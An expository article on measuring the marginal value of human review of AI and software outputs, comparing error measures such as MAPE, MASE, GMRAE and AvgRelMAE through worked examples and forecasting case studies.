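# Measuring What Human Review Adds to AI Outputs When Tasks Differ in Scale and Difficulty

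## The question and why simple averages disagree

Human review of AI output means that a person checks, corrects or approves what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. For example, a demand planner might revise a program's sales forecast, or a judge might read an algorithm's bail recommendation before deciding. Organisations pay for review because they expect the person to catch mistakes, and some laws require it, such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Whether review improves the output has to be measured, and the results vary. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in which staff adjusted a computer's forecasts. The adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias (the tendency to err in one direction) for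 only just over half of the products.

Much of the discussion of human review skips the question of what it adds to AI outputs. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety without describing what the human does. They advise anyone who meets it to ask what effect the person has, and whether there is evidence for it. Measuring that effect takes some care, because an organisation's tasks usually differ in units, size and difficulty, and sensible ways of averaging over them can give opposite answers on the same data.

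### Terms

The AI-alone output is what the AI system produces before any person changes it. The reviewed output is the result after a person has accepted, edited or replaced the AI-alone output. If the reviewer accepts the AI-alone output unchanged, it also counts as the reviewed output.

Loss is a number that measures how bad an error is. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that in decision theory, a loss function gives the monetary or societal cost of taking a certain action when a certain outcome occurs. Often nobody has worked out that cost, so people use the size of the error instead.

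That substitution can change which forecaster scores best, even within a single task. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. One knew the process that generated the prices and forecast its true mean each day. The second always forecast 5, and the third always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest average squared error. But the one who always forecast 0.05 did best on percentage error and, narrowly, on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the one who always forecast 5 did best when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the loss function beforehand, or telling them exactly which quantity to forecast, such as the mean or the median, and then scoring them with a measure that suits that quantity.

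With a loss chosen, the marginal value of review is the loss avoided by adding review to the AI-alone output, less what the review costs:

marginal value of review = loss of AI-alone output − loss of reviewed output − cost of review

Business forecasters have used something similar for years. In *FVA*, Gilliland (2013) defines "forecast value added" as the change in a performance metric attributable to one step of the forecasting process. In his worked table, the average percentage error is 40% for the statistical forecast and 42% after management's override, so the override's value added is −2 percentage points. That figure excludes the cost of the managers' time, which Gilliland considers afterwards by treating any step that fails to improve the forecast as waste.

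His data requirements apply here unchanged. For every item and period, the organisation keeps the forecast before the override, the forecast after it, and the actual value. A firm that stores only the final version cannot later work out what its reviewers contributed.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether review "works" may have any of three comparisons in mind.

One is the effect of having a reviewer on all outputs, found by comparing all AI-alone outputs with all reviewed outputs, including those the reviewer left unchanged. Measuring the marginal value of review requires this comparison because the organisation pays for the reviewer's attention to every output. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) measured a version of this effect in money at a car parts retailer, where managers could override a data-driven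 tool. Their overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions.

Another is the effect on only the outputs the reviewer changed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions this way and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overrode it. Forecasting researchers often look only at changed outputs too. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, had 6,882 forecasts from a maker of household and personal care products and measured the accuracy of adjustments on the 4,779 (69%) that staff had changed.

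An unchanged output contributes a difference of zero, so the average effect on all outputs equals the average effect on changed outputs multiplied by the share changed. In the Davydenko and Fildes data, 69% of forecasts were changed, so if the changes had cut the error of those forecasts by an average of 10 units (an invented figure), the average cut across all forecasts would be 6.9 units. The two effects therefore always have the same sign before costs, but may differ in sign after them. A reviewer who changes one output in a hundred, and saves 10 euros each time, saves an average of 0.10 euros per output. If reading each output costs 0.20 euros, the review loses money.

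Selection is also a problem, because reviewers choose which outputs to change, presumably those where they think they know better than the AI. The effect on those outputs is therefore a poor guide to the effect of changing more outputs.

The remaining comparison measures the effect of giving AI to a person. The baseline is the person working alone, and no AI-alone output is needed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials of this kind, which randomise people to have access to AI or not and measure the effect on their performance. Many people call these uplift studies, but "uplift" has several meanings. According to the same paper, the UK AI Safety Institute used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm, while OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant the change in performance from one version of a model to another.

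A single trial shows how much these effects can differ. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received an algorithm's risk assessment in a randomly selected subset of cases. The assessment includes a recommendation for either cash bail or release without a deposit. Receiving it shifted the judge's decisions towards the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on the rate of wrong decisions.

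Yet the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge with the algorithm. Its error rate was significantly higher for two of the outcomes studied, failure to appear in court and new violent crime, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended. Adding the judge therefore reduced error, so the finding that the recommendations "did not help" does not mean that the judge and the algorithm were interchangeable.

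### Scale and difficulty

Tasks differ in scale when their units or magnitudes differ. A forecast for a popular shampoo may miss by 200 cases and a forecast for a niche one by 2. If the firm starts counting one product in bottles instead of cases, with twelve bottles to the case, every error for that product becomes twelve times as large, although the forecasts are no better or worse. Any average of raw errors across tasks therefore depends on the units chosen and on how much each product sells.

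Tasks differ in difficulty when the AI or the person gets some of them wrong more often than others. Difficulty does not depend on size, since a ten-euro invoice can be harder to check than a million-euro one. Dividing errors by a reference quantity does not remove differences in difficulty either. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI system's mistakes and introduces none. With the same reviewing skill, accuracy rises by 20 percentage points on a batch where the AI gets 40% of the answers wrong, but by only 2 points on a batch where it gets 4% wrong.

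Difficulty for the AI and difficulty for the person are also related but separate. Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested language models on 200 Dutch word puzzles and collected three people's answers to each. Every answer is right or wrong, so scale plays no part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 95.3% of the 57 puzzles that all three people got right and 72.5% of the 43 that none of them got right.

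That is about 31 puzzles where the AI was right and three people were wrong, and about 3 where all three people were right and the AI was wrong. A reviewer who replaced the AI's answers with their own would do far more harm than good on these puzzles. A reviewer who looked at the AI's answer first might do much better, since a solution to a word puzzle is easier to recognise than to find. The study did not test that.

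*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that AI models were not good at estimating how hard test questions are for students. GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulty, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and those of the older GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.44. The models' estimates matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results. Newer models may do better, but for now it seems safer to measure how hard items are for reviewers by testing actual reviewers rather than rely on a model's estimates.

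### Two tasks, four averages

Differences in scale alone are enough to produce contradictory verdicts. Take two tasks, each with an AI-alone output and a reviewed output:

| | True value | AI-alone error | Reviewed error | AI-alone error, % | Reviewed error, % | Reviewed ÷ AI-alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Task B | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |

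Review doubled the error on the small task and halved it on the large one. Here is what four common averages make of that, with the question that each one answers:

| Average | Result | Verdict | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 101 → 52 | Review helped | How many units of error does review remove per task, if a unit matters equally everywhere? |
| Mean percentage error | 20% → 25% | Review hurt | How does error change as a share of the true value, if each task counts equally? |
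| Arithmetic mean of the error ratios | 1.25 | Review hurt | How large is the reviewed error on average, measured in multiples of the AI's own error on that task? |
| Geometric mean of the error ratios | 1.00 | No change | By what factor does review typically multiply the error, if a doubling and a halving cancel out? |

Each of these calculations is correct, but with the arithmetic mean of the ratios, which version looks worse depends on which error is the numerator. If we instead divide the AI-alone error by the reviewed error, the ratios become 0.5 and 2, and their mean is again 1.25. The AI-alone version now looks 25% worse than the reviewed one, although the original ratios showed the reverse.

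Davydenko and Fildes use the same pair of ratios to explain why this happens. Halving an error moves its ratio from 1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.5, while doubling it moves the ratio from 1 to 2, a penalty of 1. The arithmetic mean therefore favors whichever version's error is in the denominator. For any set of positive ratios, the arithmetic mean multiplied by the arithmetic mean of the inverted ratios is at least 1, with equality only when all the ratios are the same. Both means can therefore exceed 1, but they can never both fall below it. The geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product, doesn't have this problem because inverting the ratios inverts the mean. In this example, it is 1.00 either way.

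The geometric mean is consistent, but it can be the wrong average when the total matters. Smith (1988) argued this about computer benchmarks in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, a reply to an article by Fleming and Wallace that had recommended the geometric mean. In his example, one computer runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and another runs them in 10 seconds and 100 seconds. The geometric mean rates the two machines as equally fast, although the totals are 1,001 seconds and 110 seconds. For a user who needs both programs run, Smith argued, the geometric mean is "consistently wrong". His objection applies to human review wherever errors add up to a meaningful total, such as euros lost or hours wasted. It has less force where they can't be added meaningfully, as when some errors are in kilograms and others are in days.

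The disagreement in the two-task example comes from the relative weight given to errors in the two tasks. If a unit of error in task A counts *p* times as much as a unit of error in task B, the total loss is 2*p* + 200 for the AI-alone outputs and 4*p* + 100 for the reviewed ones, so review reduces the loss whenever *p* is below 50.

Mean absolute error sets *p* at 1. Mean percentage error divides the errors by 10 and by 1,000, which sets *p* at 100. The mean of the ratios to the AI-alone error also sets *p* at 100, because it divides by 2 and by 200. Inverting the ratios means dividing by 4 and by 100 instead, which sets *p* at 25, and review then comes out better. Each version can therefore appear worse than the other because the two sets of ratios use different values of *p*. The geometric mean does not use a fixed value of *p*.

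An organisation that knows roughly what its errors cost can use those costs in place of these accidental weights. It can then subtract the cost of the review, which it can't do with a geometric mean of 1.00 because that isn't in euros. If a unit of error costs one euro in both tasks, and checking an output takes 30 euros of someone's time, review lowers the average loss by 49 euros and its marginal value is 19 euros per task.

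## Percentage, scaled and relative error measures

Errors in cases, days and euros can be averaged together only after their units are removed, usually by dividing each error by a reference quantity. Percentage errors use the true value as the divisor, scaled errors use the typical error of a simple benchmark forecast, and relative errors use the error of a competing output, which for human review is the AI-alone output. As in the two-task example, the divisor also determines how much a unit of error counts on each task.

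Most of these measures come from forecasting. Here, a task is a set of similar outputs, such as the monthly sales forecasts for one product, and an item is a single output in that set.

### Percentage errors

MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, averages the size of each error as a share of the true value:

MAPE = 100% × mean of ( |true value − output| ÷ true value )

Percentage errors are popular with businesses. In the surveys that Gneiting collected, 9% of firms used them in 1982, and between 44% and 52% did in three later surveys, the last from 2007. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a guide to these measures, explains that percentage errors were meant for products that sell in large volumes, where they are easy to communicate as a percentage loss. They also stay the same when a firm switches from counting sales in cases to counting them in bottles. However, they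 need a quantity with a natural zero. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit don't have one, so the same forecast miss gives a different percentage error on each scale.

Small true values cause the best-known problem with percentage errors. If the true value is 1 and the output is 11, the error is 1,000%. If that item is in a batch with 99 others that are each off by 10%, the batch's MAPE is 19.9%, and about half of that comes from the one item. When the true value is zero, the percentage error is undefined. Some software drops such items, which, according to the guide, amounts to treating accuracy at zero as unimportant. Dropping them would be inappropriate when scoring a reviewer whose job includes identifying products that won't sell.

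MAPE also favours low outputs. If neither the output nor the true value can be negative, an output that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, but there is no limit for one that is too high. Davydenko and Fildes illustrate this with an example from Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in which the true values are spread evenly between 10 and 50. The best constant forecast under absolute error is the midpoint, 30, yet a forecast of 22 has the better MAPE. Working out the averages gives:

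| Forecast | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.0 | 44.1% |
| 22 | 11.6 | 38.2% |

A reviewer who lowered every forecast from 30 to 22 would make the average miss 16% larger and could still report a better MAPE.

Gneiting's analysis explains where the 22 comes from. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median of the possible values, while under percentage error it is the median after weighting each value *y* in proportion to 1/*y*. In the example, a value of 10 gets five times the weight of a value of 50, so the median drops from 30 to the square root of 10 × 50, or about 22.4. In his asset-price simulation, so many prices were close to zero that lowering the forecast always reduced the average percentage error. A forecaster who always answered 0.0000000001 had an average percentage error of 100%, compared with about 26 million percent for the forecaster who knew the true mean.

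Both problems shrink when the true values are well above zero and vary little. If they are spread evenly between 90 and 110, the forecast with the lowest MAPE is 99.5, and hardly anyone would mind the difference from 100. MAPE works best on data like this, and according to the guide, so does almost any other measure. MAPE can also be the right measure if the harm is proportional to the percentage error. For example, customers might care about a repair estimate being 20% out, whatever the size of the bill.

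### Medians, trimming and symmetric MAPE

The median absolute percentage error, or MdAPE, is the middle value of the absolute percentage errors. Extreme percentages can't distort it, but it doesn't reflect how large the worse half of the errors are. Suppose an AI system is off by 10% on each of 100 items. A reviewer reduces the error to 8% on 60 of them and raises it to 80% on the other 40. The MdAPE falls from 10% to 8%, while the MAPE rises from 10% to 36.8%.

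Trimming is a compromise in which the analyst discards a small share of the most extreme percentage errors, often 2%, and averages the rest. Davydenko and Fildes object that the choice of share is subjective, because nobody knows the right one. They also object that trimming pulls the average down, because percentage errors have a long tail on one side only, and that the size of this effect depends on the trim level and the number of items. Trimming can also hide damage done by human review. If the reviewer ruins two outputs in a hundred, a 2% trim may remove exactly those two.

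Symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, changes the divisor to the average of the true value and the output:

sMAPE = mean of ( 200% × |true value − output| ÷ ( |true value| + |output| ) )

Makridakis proposed the idea in 1993, and several forecasting competitions adopted it. The measure is symmetric in that it gives the same result if the true value and the output are swapped, but it penalizes an output that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the true value is 100, an output of 150 has a symmetric percentage error of 40%, and an output of 50 has one of 67%. sMAPE is therefore biased towards high outputs, the opposite of MAPE's bias. The bias can be mild. In the example with values from 10 to 50, sMAPE is lowest at a forecast of about 30.5.

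When the true value is zero, sMAPE gives every output other than zero the maximum score of 200%, so a reviewer who reduces the error without eliminating it gets no credit. For example, if the AI system forecasts sales of 500 for a product that sells nothing and the reviewer cuts the forecast to 1, both versions score 200%. One variant keeps the divisor from falling below a fixed floor of about 0.6. But *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* argues that a floor of that size can't suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that never rises above 1.

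### The ratio of mean error to mean value

A sturdier approach divides once, after averaging. The ratio of the mean absolute error to the mean true value goes by several names, including MAD/MEAN and WAPE (weighted absolute percentage error):

MAD/MEAN = sum of |true value − output| ÷ sum of true values

A single zero no longer matters, because the divisor is a sum over many items. Kolassa and Schütz recommended this ratio, known as MAD/mean, over MAPE for that reason. It works less well when the data have trends or seasonality. If sales are growing quickly, the mean is not typical of any particular month, and how much an error counts depends on which months are averaged.

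With several tasks, the analyst can average the per-series ratios or calculate one pooled ratio. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a human-supervised system for pharmaceutical sales forecasts, calls for both, with the average describing a typical series and the pooled ratio showing total error relative to total volume. The pooled ratio has the same divisor for the AI-alone and reviewed outputs, so it always leads to the same conclusion about review as the plain MAE. It is easier to read than the MAE but does not correct for differences in scale. The per-series average removes the units but makes a unit of error count less on tasks with large true values.

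### Scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in 2006 to avoid dividing by true values. MASE divides each forecast error by the average error of a naive forecast on past data from the same series. The simplest naive forecast repeats the last observed value, so the divisor is the average size of the change from one period to the next. If a product's monthly sales have typically moved by 50 cases, a forecast that misses by 100 cases has a scaled error of 2. For seasonal products, the naive forecast usually repeats the value from the same season a year earlier.

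Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) chose MASE to score point forecasts in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, because it has no units, gives series of different magnitudes comparable influence, works on series with trends, and remains usable when the test period contains zeros. They acknowledge that MASE becomes unstable when the naive error is close to zero, and they checked that this did not happen in their tasks.

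*This Time is Different* (2025), which tests forecasting models on monitoring data from computer systems, found some series so flat that the naive error was zero or close to it, so scaled errors could become extremely large. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes other practical problems with scaled errors. After a sudden change in the level of a series, past errors are a poor basis for judging present ones. Forecasts many months ahead look bad when compared with a naive forecast for one month ahead. Business users also find it hard to interpret a comparison with a benchmark's past errors.

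Many AI outputs aren't part of a time series. An AI system that estimates repair bills has no "last value" to repeat, so the analyst would have to pick another simple rule, such as always guessing the average bill.

The more interesting objection concerns the averaging. Let Qᵢ be the naive error for task *i*, let nᵢ be the number of items in the task, and let N be the total number of items. MASE averages the scaled errors over every item:

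MASE = (1/N) × Σ over tasks of [ Σ over items of |error| ÷ Qᵢ ]

Within a task, Qᵢ is the same for every item, and the absolute errors add up to nᵢ × MAEᵢ. Substituting gives:

MASE = (1/N) × Σ nᵢ × ( MAEᵢ ÷ Qᵢ )

Davydenko and Fildes showed that MASE is an arithmetic mean of MAE ratios, weighted by the number of items. Such a mean is lopsided because an MAE five times the benchmark's raises it five times as much as an MAE one fifth of the benchmark's lowers it.

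In the usual version, this bias favours the naive forecast. Its effect on a comparison between AI-alone and reviewed outputs is less obvious, since both have the same Qᵢ. Suppose two tasks have equally many items, and the AI system does exactly as well as the naive forecast on both, so its MASE is 1. If review halves the error on one task and doubles it on the other, MASE rises to 1.25. But if the AI system had a scaled error of 1 on the task that review improved and 0.5 on the task that it made worse, the changes would be −0.5 and +0.5, and MASE would stay the same. Whether a halving offsets a doubling therefore depends on how the AI system compared with the naive forecast on each task, even though the naive forecast is not one of the options being compared.

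Using the AI-alone output as the benchmark removes the naive forecast but brings back the full bias, this time against review. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010) rescaled MASE this way for one manufacturer's forecasts and got 1.02, a slight loss from human adjustment. The geometric mean of the same ratios was 0.90, an improvement.

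### Item-by-item relative errors

A relative error is the reviewed error divided by the AI-alone error, as in the two-task example, but calculated separately for every item. Dividing by the AI system's error on the very same item takes out some of the difficulty as well as the scale, since an item that was hard for the AI system has a large divisor. The geometric mean relative absolute error, GMRAE, averages the logarithms of these ratios and converts back:

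GMRAE = exp( mean of ln( |reviewed error| ÷ |AI-alone error| ) )

Errors of zero are a serious problem for this measure. If the AI-alone output was exactly right, the ratio divides by zero. If the reviewer makes an output exactly right, the ratio is zero, and so is the whole geometric mean. Analysts usually leave out such items, which are common when the outputs are sales counts or other whole numbers. But this discards the reviewer's perfect corrections and the perfect AI outputs that the reviewer spoiled.

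GMRAE can mislead even without zeros. Davydenko and Fildes compare two methods on one series. One method's errors are normal, and the other's follow a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Both distributions have a variance of 3, so the methods have the same root mean square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error). Yet in a million simulated pairs, the GMRAE was about 0.69, as if the heavy-tailed method were 31% better. When they reduced the variance of the normal errors to 2.5, the heavy-tailed method became worse on RMSE but still looked much better on GMRAE.

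The ratio of the mean absolute errors, which they don't give for this example, follows from the formulas for the two distributions and lies in between:

| Variance of the normal errors | Ratio of RMSEs | Ratio of MAEs | GMRAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Every ratio has the heavy-tailed method in the numerator, so a value below 1 favours it. For a given variance, a heavy-tailed distribution has many errors close to zero and a few enormous ones. Logarithms magnify differences among tiny errors and compress those among huge ones, so reducing an error from 0.02 to 0.01 improves GMRAE exactly as much as reducing one from 2,000 to 1,000. A reviewer who improves outputs that were already nearly right but occasionally adds an extra zero to a number could therefore have an excellent GMRAE.

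### AvgRelMAE

The average relative MAE, AvgRelMAE, keeps the geometric mean but averages the errors within each task before taking any ratio. Davydenko and Fildes proposed it for the case of people adjusting a computer's forecasts, so it carries over to AI review directly. With the AI-alone output as the benchmark, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each task, collect the items that have an AI-alone output, a reviewed output and a known true value. Call their number nᵢ. To measure the effect of reviewing everything, include the items that the reviewer left unchanged.
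2. Calculate the MAE of the AI-alone outputs and the MAE of the reviewed outputs on those items.
3. Divide the reviewed MAE by the AI-alone MAE to get the task's ratio, rᵢ.
4. Take the natural logarithm of rᵢ and multiply it by nᵢ.
5. Add up the results, divide by the total number of items, and apply the exponential function.

As a formula:

AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ )

Here is an invented firm with three tasks in three different units:

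| Task | Items | AI-alone MAE | Reviewed MAE | rᵢ | ln rᵢ | nᵢ ln rᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo sales (cases) | 24 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | −0.288 | −6.90 |
| Delivery times (days) | 12 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.223 | 2.68 |
| Repair bills (euros) | 4 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | −0.693 | −2.77 |

The last column adds up to −7.00. Dividing by 40 items gives −0.175, and exp(−0.175) is 0.84, so review reduced the MAE by 16% on average.

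Taking logarithms makes a halving and a doubling cancel out, since ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 0.5 = −0.69, and in general ln(1/*r*) = −ln *r*. Fleming and Wallace argued in 1986 that averages of benchmark ratios should have this property, and much of forecasting has followed them. They also argued that rankings based on the geometric mean do not depend on the choice of benchmark, which is useful when comparing more than two versions. The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by the geometric mean of the denominators, so changing the benchmark multiplies every version's score by the same number.

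Arithmetic means lack this property. Suppose we want to know which of two reviewers, P and Q, is better, based on two tasks. The AI system has errors of 2 and 200 on these tasks, and a naive forecast has errors of 8 and 150. P's versions have errors of 4 and 100, and Q's have errors of 2.5 and 200.

| | Arithmetic mean, ratio to AI-alone | Arithmetic mean, ratio to naive | Geometric mean, ratio to AI-alone | Geometric mean, ratio to naive |
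|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer P | 1.25 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Reviewer Q | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.12 | 0.65 |

By the arithmetic mean, Q is better than P when the AI system is the benchmark, but P is better when the naive forecast is. By the geometric mean, P is better by a factor of 1.12 with either benchmark.

Recent forecasting benchmarks mostly use geometric means for such reasons. Shchur and colleagues report a "skill score", which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the error ratios, and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) adopts the same score. This score counts every task equally, whereas AvgRelMAE counts a task with 24 items six times as heavily as one with 4. Weighting by items seems sensible if the tasks are samples of different sizes, since a ratio based on 4 items is mostly noise. But it makes the result depend on how the firm happens to collect its data. With equal weights, the AvgRelMAE of the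 three tasks above would be 0.78 instead of 0.84, because the repair bills, where review did best, would count for more.

### Few items, near-zero errors and zeros

With one item per task, AvgRelMAE is the same as GMRAE and has the same faults. With a few items per task, some of the bias remains if the reviewed errors have heavier or lighter tails than the AI-alone errors. A small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution usually contains none of the very large errors, so its MAE is usually too low, and the logarithm gives little weight to the rare samples in which the MAE is far too high. In the example with the t-distribution, AvgRelMAE would start at 0.69 with one item per task and approach the true ratio of the MAEs, 0.80, as the number of items grew. Davydenko and Fildes found in experiments that the bias becomes negligible with more than four items per task. Pooling errors before dividing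 is common elsewhere too. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) does it for each series in its live test of European electricity forecasts.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* raises a different objection, that in a geometric mean a nearly perfect result on one series can outweigh bad results on all the others. For example, if ten tasks have equal numbers of items, and review makes the error 50% larger on nine of them but reduces it to a hundredth of its original size on the tenth, the AvgRelMAE is 0.91, which looks like a 9% improvement.

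Two common safeguards against extreme ratios do not resolve this example. Shchur and colleagues clip ratios to between 0.01 and 100, which leaves a ratio of 0.01 unchanged. They note that clipping also removes the guarantee that the ranking is the same for every benchmark. Davydenko and Fildes suggest trimming the most extreme values of nᵢ ln rᵢ, with 5% at each end as a reasonable default and anything from 2% to 10% acceptable. With ten tasks, a 5% trim rounds down to zero tasks, so the result remains a 9% improvement. A 10% trim removes one task at each end and gives an AvgRelMAE of 1.5, a 50% deterioration. Trimming works better with hundreds of tasks, particularly because log ratios tend to be roughly symmetric, so cutting both ends shifts the average less than it does for percentage errors. With ten tasks, it is better to report all ten ratios.

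If a task's MAE is exactly zero, the calculation fails altogether. An AI-alone MAE of zero means dividing by zero, and a reviewed MAE of zero has no logarithm. Researchers have tried at least three repairs:

- Davydenko and Fildes, in a later book chapter, replace the zero with a small number such as 0.001 and then trim away the extreme ratios that result. If more than about 30% of tasks have a zero MAE, they give up on the average and report the share of tasks that improved.
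- *This Time is Different* uses a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every value before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. A halving and a doubling then no longer cancel exactly.
- *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the course of training runs, leaves the affected cases out. It excluded 17 of 150 runs of one kind because the logged series never moved from its last observed value.

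Trimming is needed when a small number replaces an MAE of zero. If the other version's MAE is 1, replacing the zero with 0.001 counts as much as about ten successive halvings of the error, and replacing it with 0.000001 counts as much as about twenty.

Leaving tasks out is cleaner, but it can hide the effects of review. Excluding tasks on which the AI system made no errors hides any damage from review, since the reviewer could only make those outputs worse. Excluding tasks with a reviewed MAE of zero also removes cases where the reviewer fixed every error. *Phorecaster365* recommends reporting undefined cases and their extent rather than replacing them with an arbitrary constant, and for review it would help to report the two kinds separately.

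### When the measures agree

Cerqueira et al. (2025), in *ModelRadar*, write that there is no consensus on the best error measure, but that in large enough samples most measures agree on which forecasting model is best. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* cites an empirical study by Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021) that found the same agreement for methods that are consistently dominant.

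This is a good defence of MAPE and MASE for choosing between forecasting models. If one model has a lower MAE than another on every task, it will also have a lower overall MAE, MASE and AvgRelMAE, because these measures differ only in how they combine the tasks. It will usually have a lower MAPE too, although MAPE depends on the individual items. The defence is weaker when the question is whether people improve a forecast. When gains and losses are as nearly balanced as in the studies that Fildes and colleagues pooled, the result depends on the weights, and a larger sample makes each measure's estimate more precise without resolving the disagreement between measures.

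### The total-loss objection

AvgRelMAE contains no information about how much is at stake in each task. This is Smith's complaint about computer benchmarks again, and the three-task firm shows how much it can matter. Suppose an error of one case of shampoo costs the firm 1 euro, an error of one day in a delivery time costs 500 euros, and an error of one euro in a repair bill costs 1 euro. Over the 40 items, the AI-alone errors cost 18,000 euros:

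| Task | Cost of AI-alone errors | Cost of reviewed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shampoo sales | €4,800 | €3,600 |
| Delivery times | €12,000 | €15,000 |
| Repair bills | €1,200 | €600 |
| Total | €18,000 | €19,200 |

The AvgRelMAE of 0.84 correctly described the typical relative change, but review still raised the cost of the firm's errors by 7% because the one task it made worse was the expensive one.

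Defenders of AvgRelMAE can reply that the weights need not be the number of items. Davydenko and Fildes themselves say that it is sometimes desirable to weight by a characteristic such as profitability. If the firm weights each task by the cost of its AI-alone errors, the geometric mean becomes 1.03, which is at least above 1 and so correctly indicates that review increased losses. The arithmetic mean of the ratios with the same weights is 1.067, or 19,200 divided by 18,000. With these weights, the arithmetic mean is the right one because it equals the ratio of total losses. The geometric mean can never be higher than that, and it makes review look better than it was whenever the ratios differ between tasks.

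They can also reply that the formula works with other losses, such as the mean squared error, in place of the MAE. This may be essential for products that sell rarely. Suppose a spare part sells 10 units in each of three months out of ten and none in the other seven. A forecast of 3 units every month, the true average, has an MAE of 4.2. A forecast of zero every month has an MAE of 3.0, so a reviewer who changed all the 3s to zeros would get a ratio of 0.71, and the firm would never stock the part. MASE has the same flaw. The mean squared error is 21 for the forecast of 3 and 30 for the forecast of zero, which gives a ratio of 1.43.

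Both replies work, but they require a price for each kind of error, and AvgRelMAE was attractive because those prices were missing. Once the firm has them, it can add up the euros directly. Review cost it an extra 1,200 euros on these 40 items, not counting the reviewer's pay.

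## How the error measure reversed the verdict on human forecast adjustments

Companies that make or sell goods need a sales forecast for every product, usually every month. Software calculates a first version from past sales. A planner then reviews it and may change it, for example because the software has no data on a promotion planned for March. At the end of March, the company can compare both versions with what customers ordered.

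When planners adjust a software forecast, they are reviewing an automatic output, and actual sales are known within weeks. The software's forecast corresponds to the AI-alone output, and the planner's final figure to the reviewed output. The software in the older studies mostly used simple methods such as exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favours recent sales. Researchers have studied planners' adjustments since the 1980s and long disagreed about whether they helped, partly because of the error measures used.

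### Two large studies that disagreed

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests a general bias towards optimism.

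The study relied mainly on MAPE, after trimming the most extreme 2% of errors, and on the median version, MdAPE. According to Davydenko and Fildes, the same adjustments improved the MdAPE but worsened the MAPE in some settings.

Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They used data from a pharmaceutical company whose head office sent software forecasts for individual products (stock-keeping units, or SKUs) to local experts in 35 countries, who could change them. The experts' forecasts were "equally good at best" and more often worse than the software's.

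Davydenko and Fildes suspect the error measure here too, but they seem to have misread its abbreviation, RMSPE, as root mean square percentage error. Low sales figures distort that measure even more than MAPE because it squares the percentage errors. In a companion paper on the same database, *Experts’ adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2010), Franses and Legerstee spell out RMSPE as root mean squared *prediction* error. This measure squares errors in the product's own units and never divides by the true value, so low sales can't have inflated it the way they inflate MAPE.

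The companion paper compares the two versions on both measures, across about 200 combinations of country and product category. It also tests a compromise forecast halfway between the expert's and the software's. For forecasts one month ahead, the improvements over the software were as follows, with negative numbers meaning that the error grew:

| | RMSPE, median | RMSPE, mean | MAPE, median | MAPE, mean |
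|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's forecast | −2.3% | −19.9% | −7.6% | −32.3% |
| Halfway between expert and software | +7.0% | +1.6% | +3.0% | −4.7% |

The experts did worse than the software on every one of these figures, and their medians were negative at all twelve horizons, from one month to one year ahead. So I would not expect a better error measure to show this company's experts beating the software. But the choice of average greatly affects how much worse they appear.

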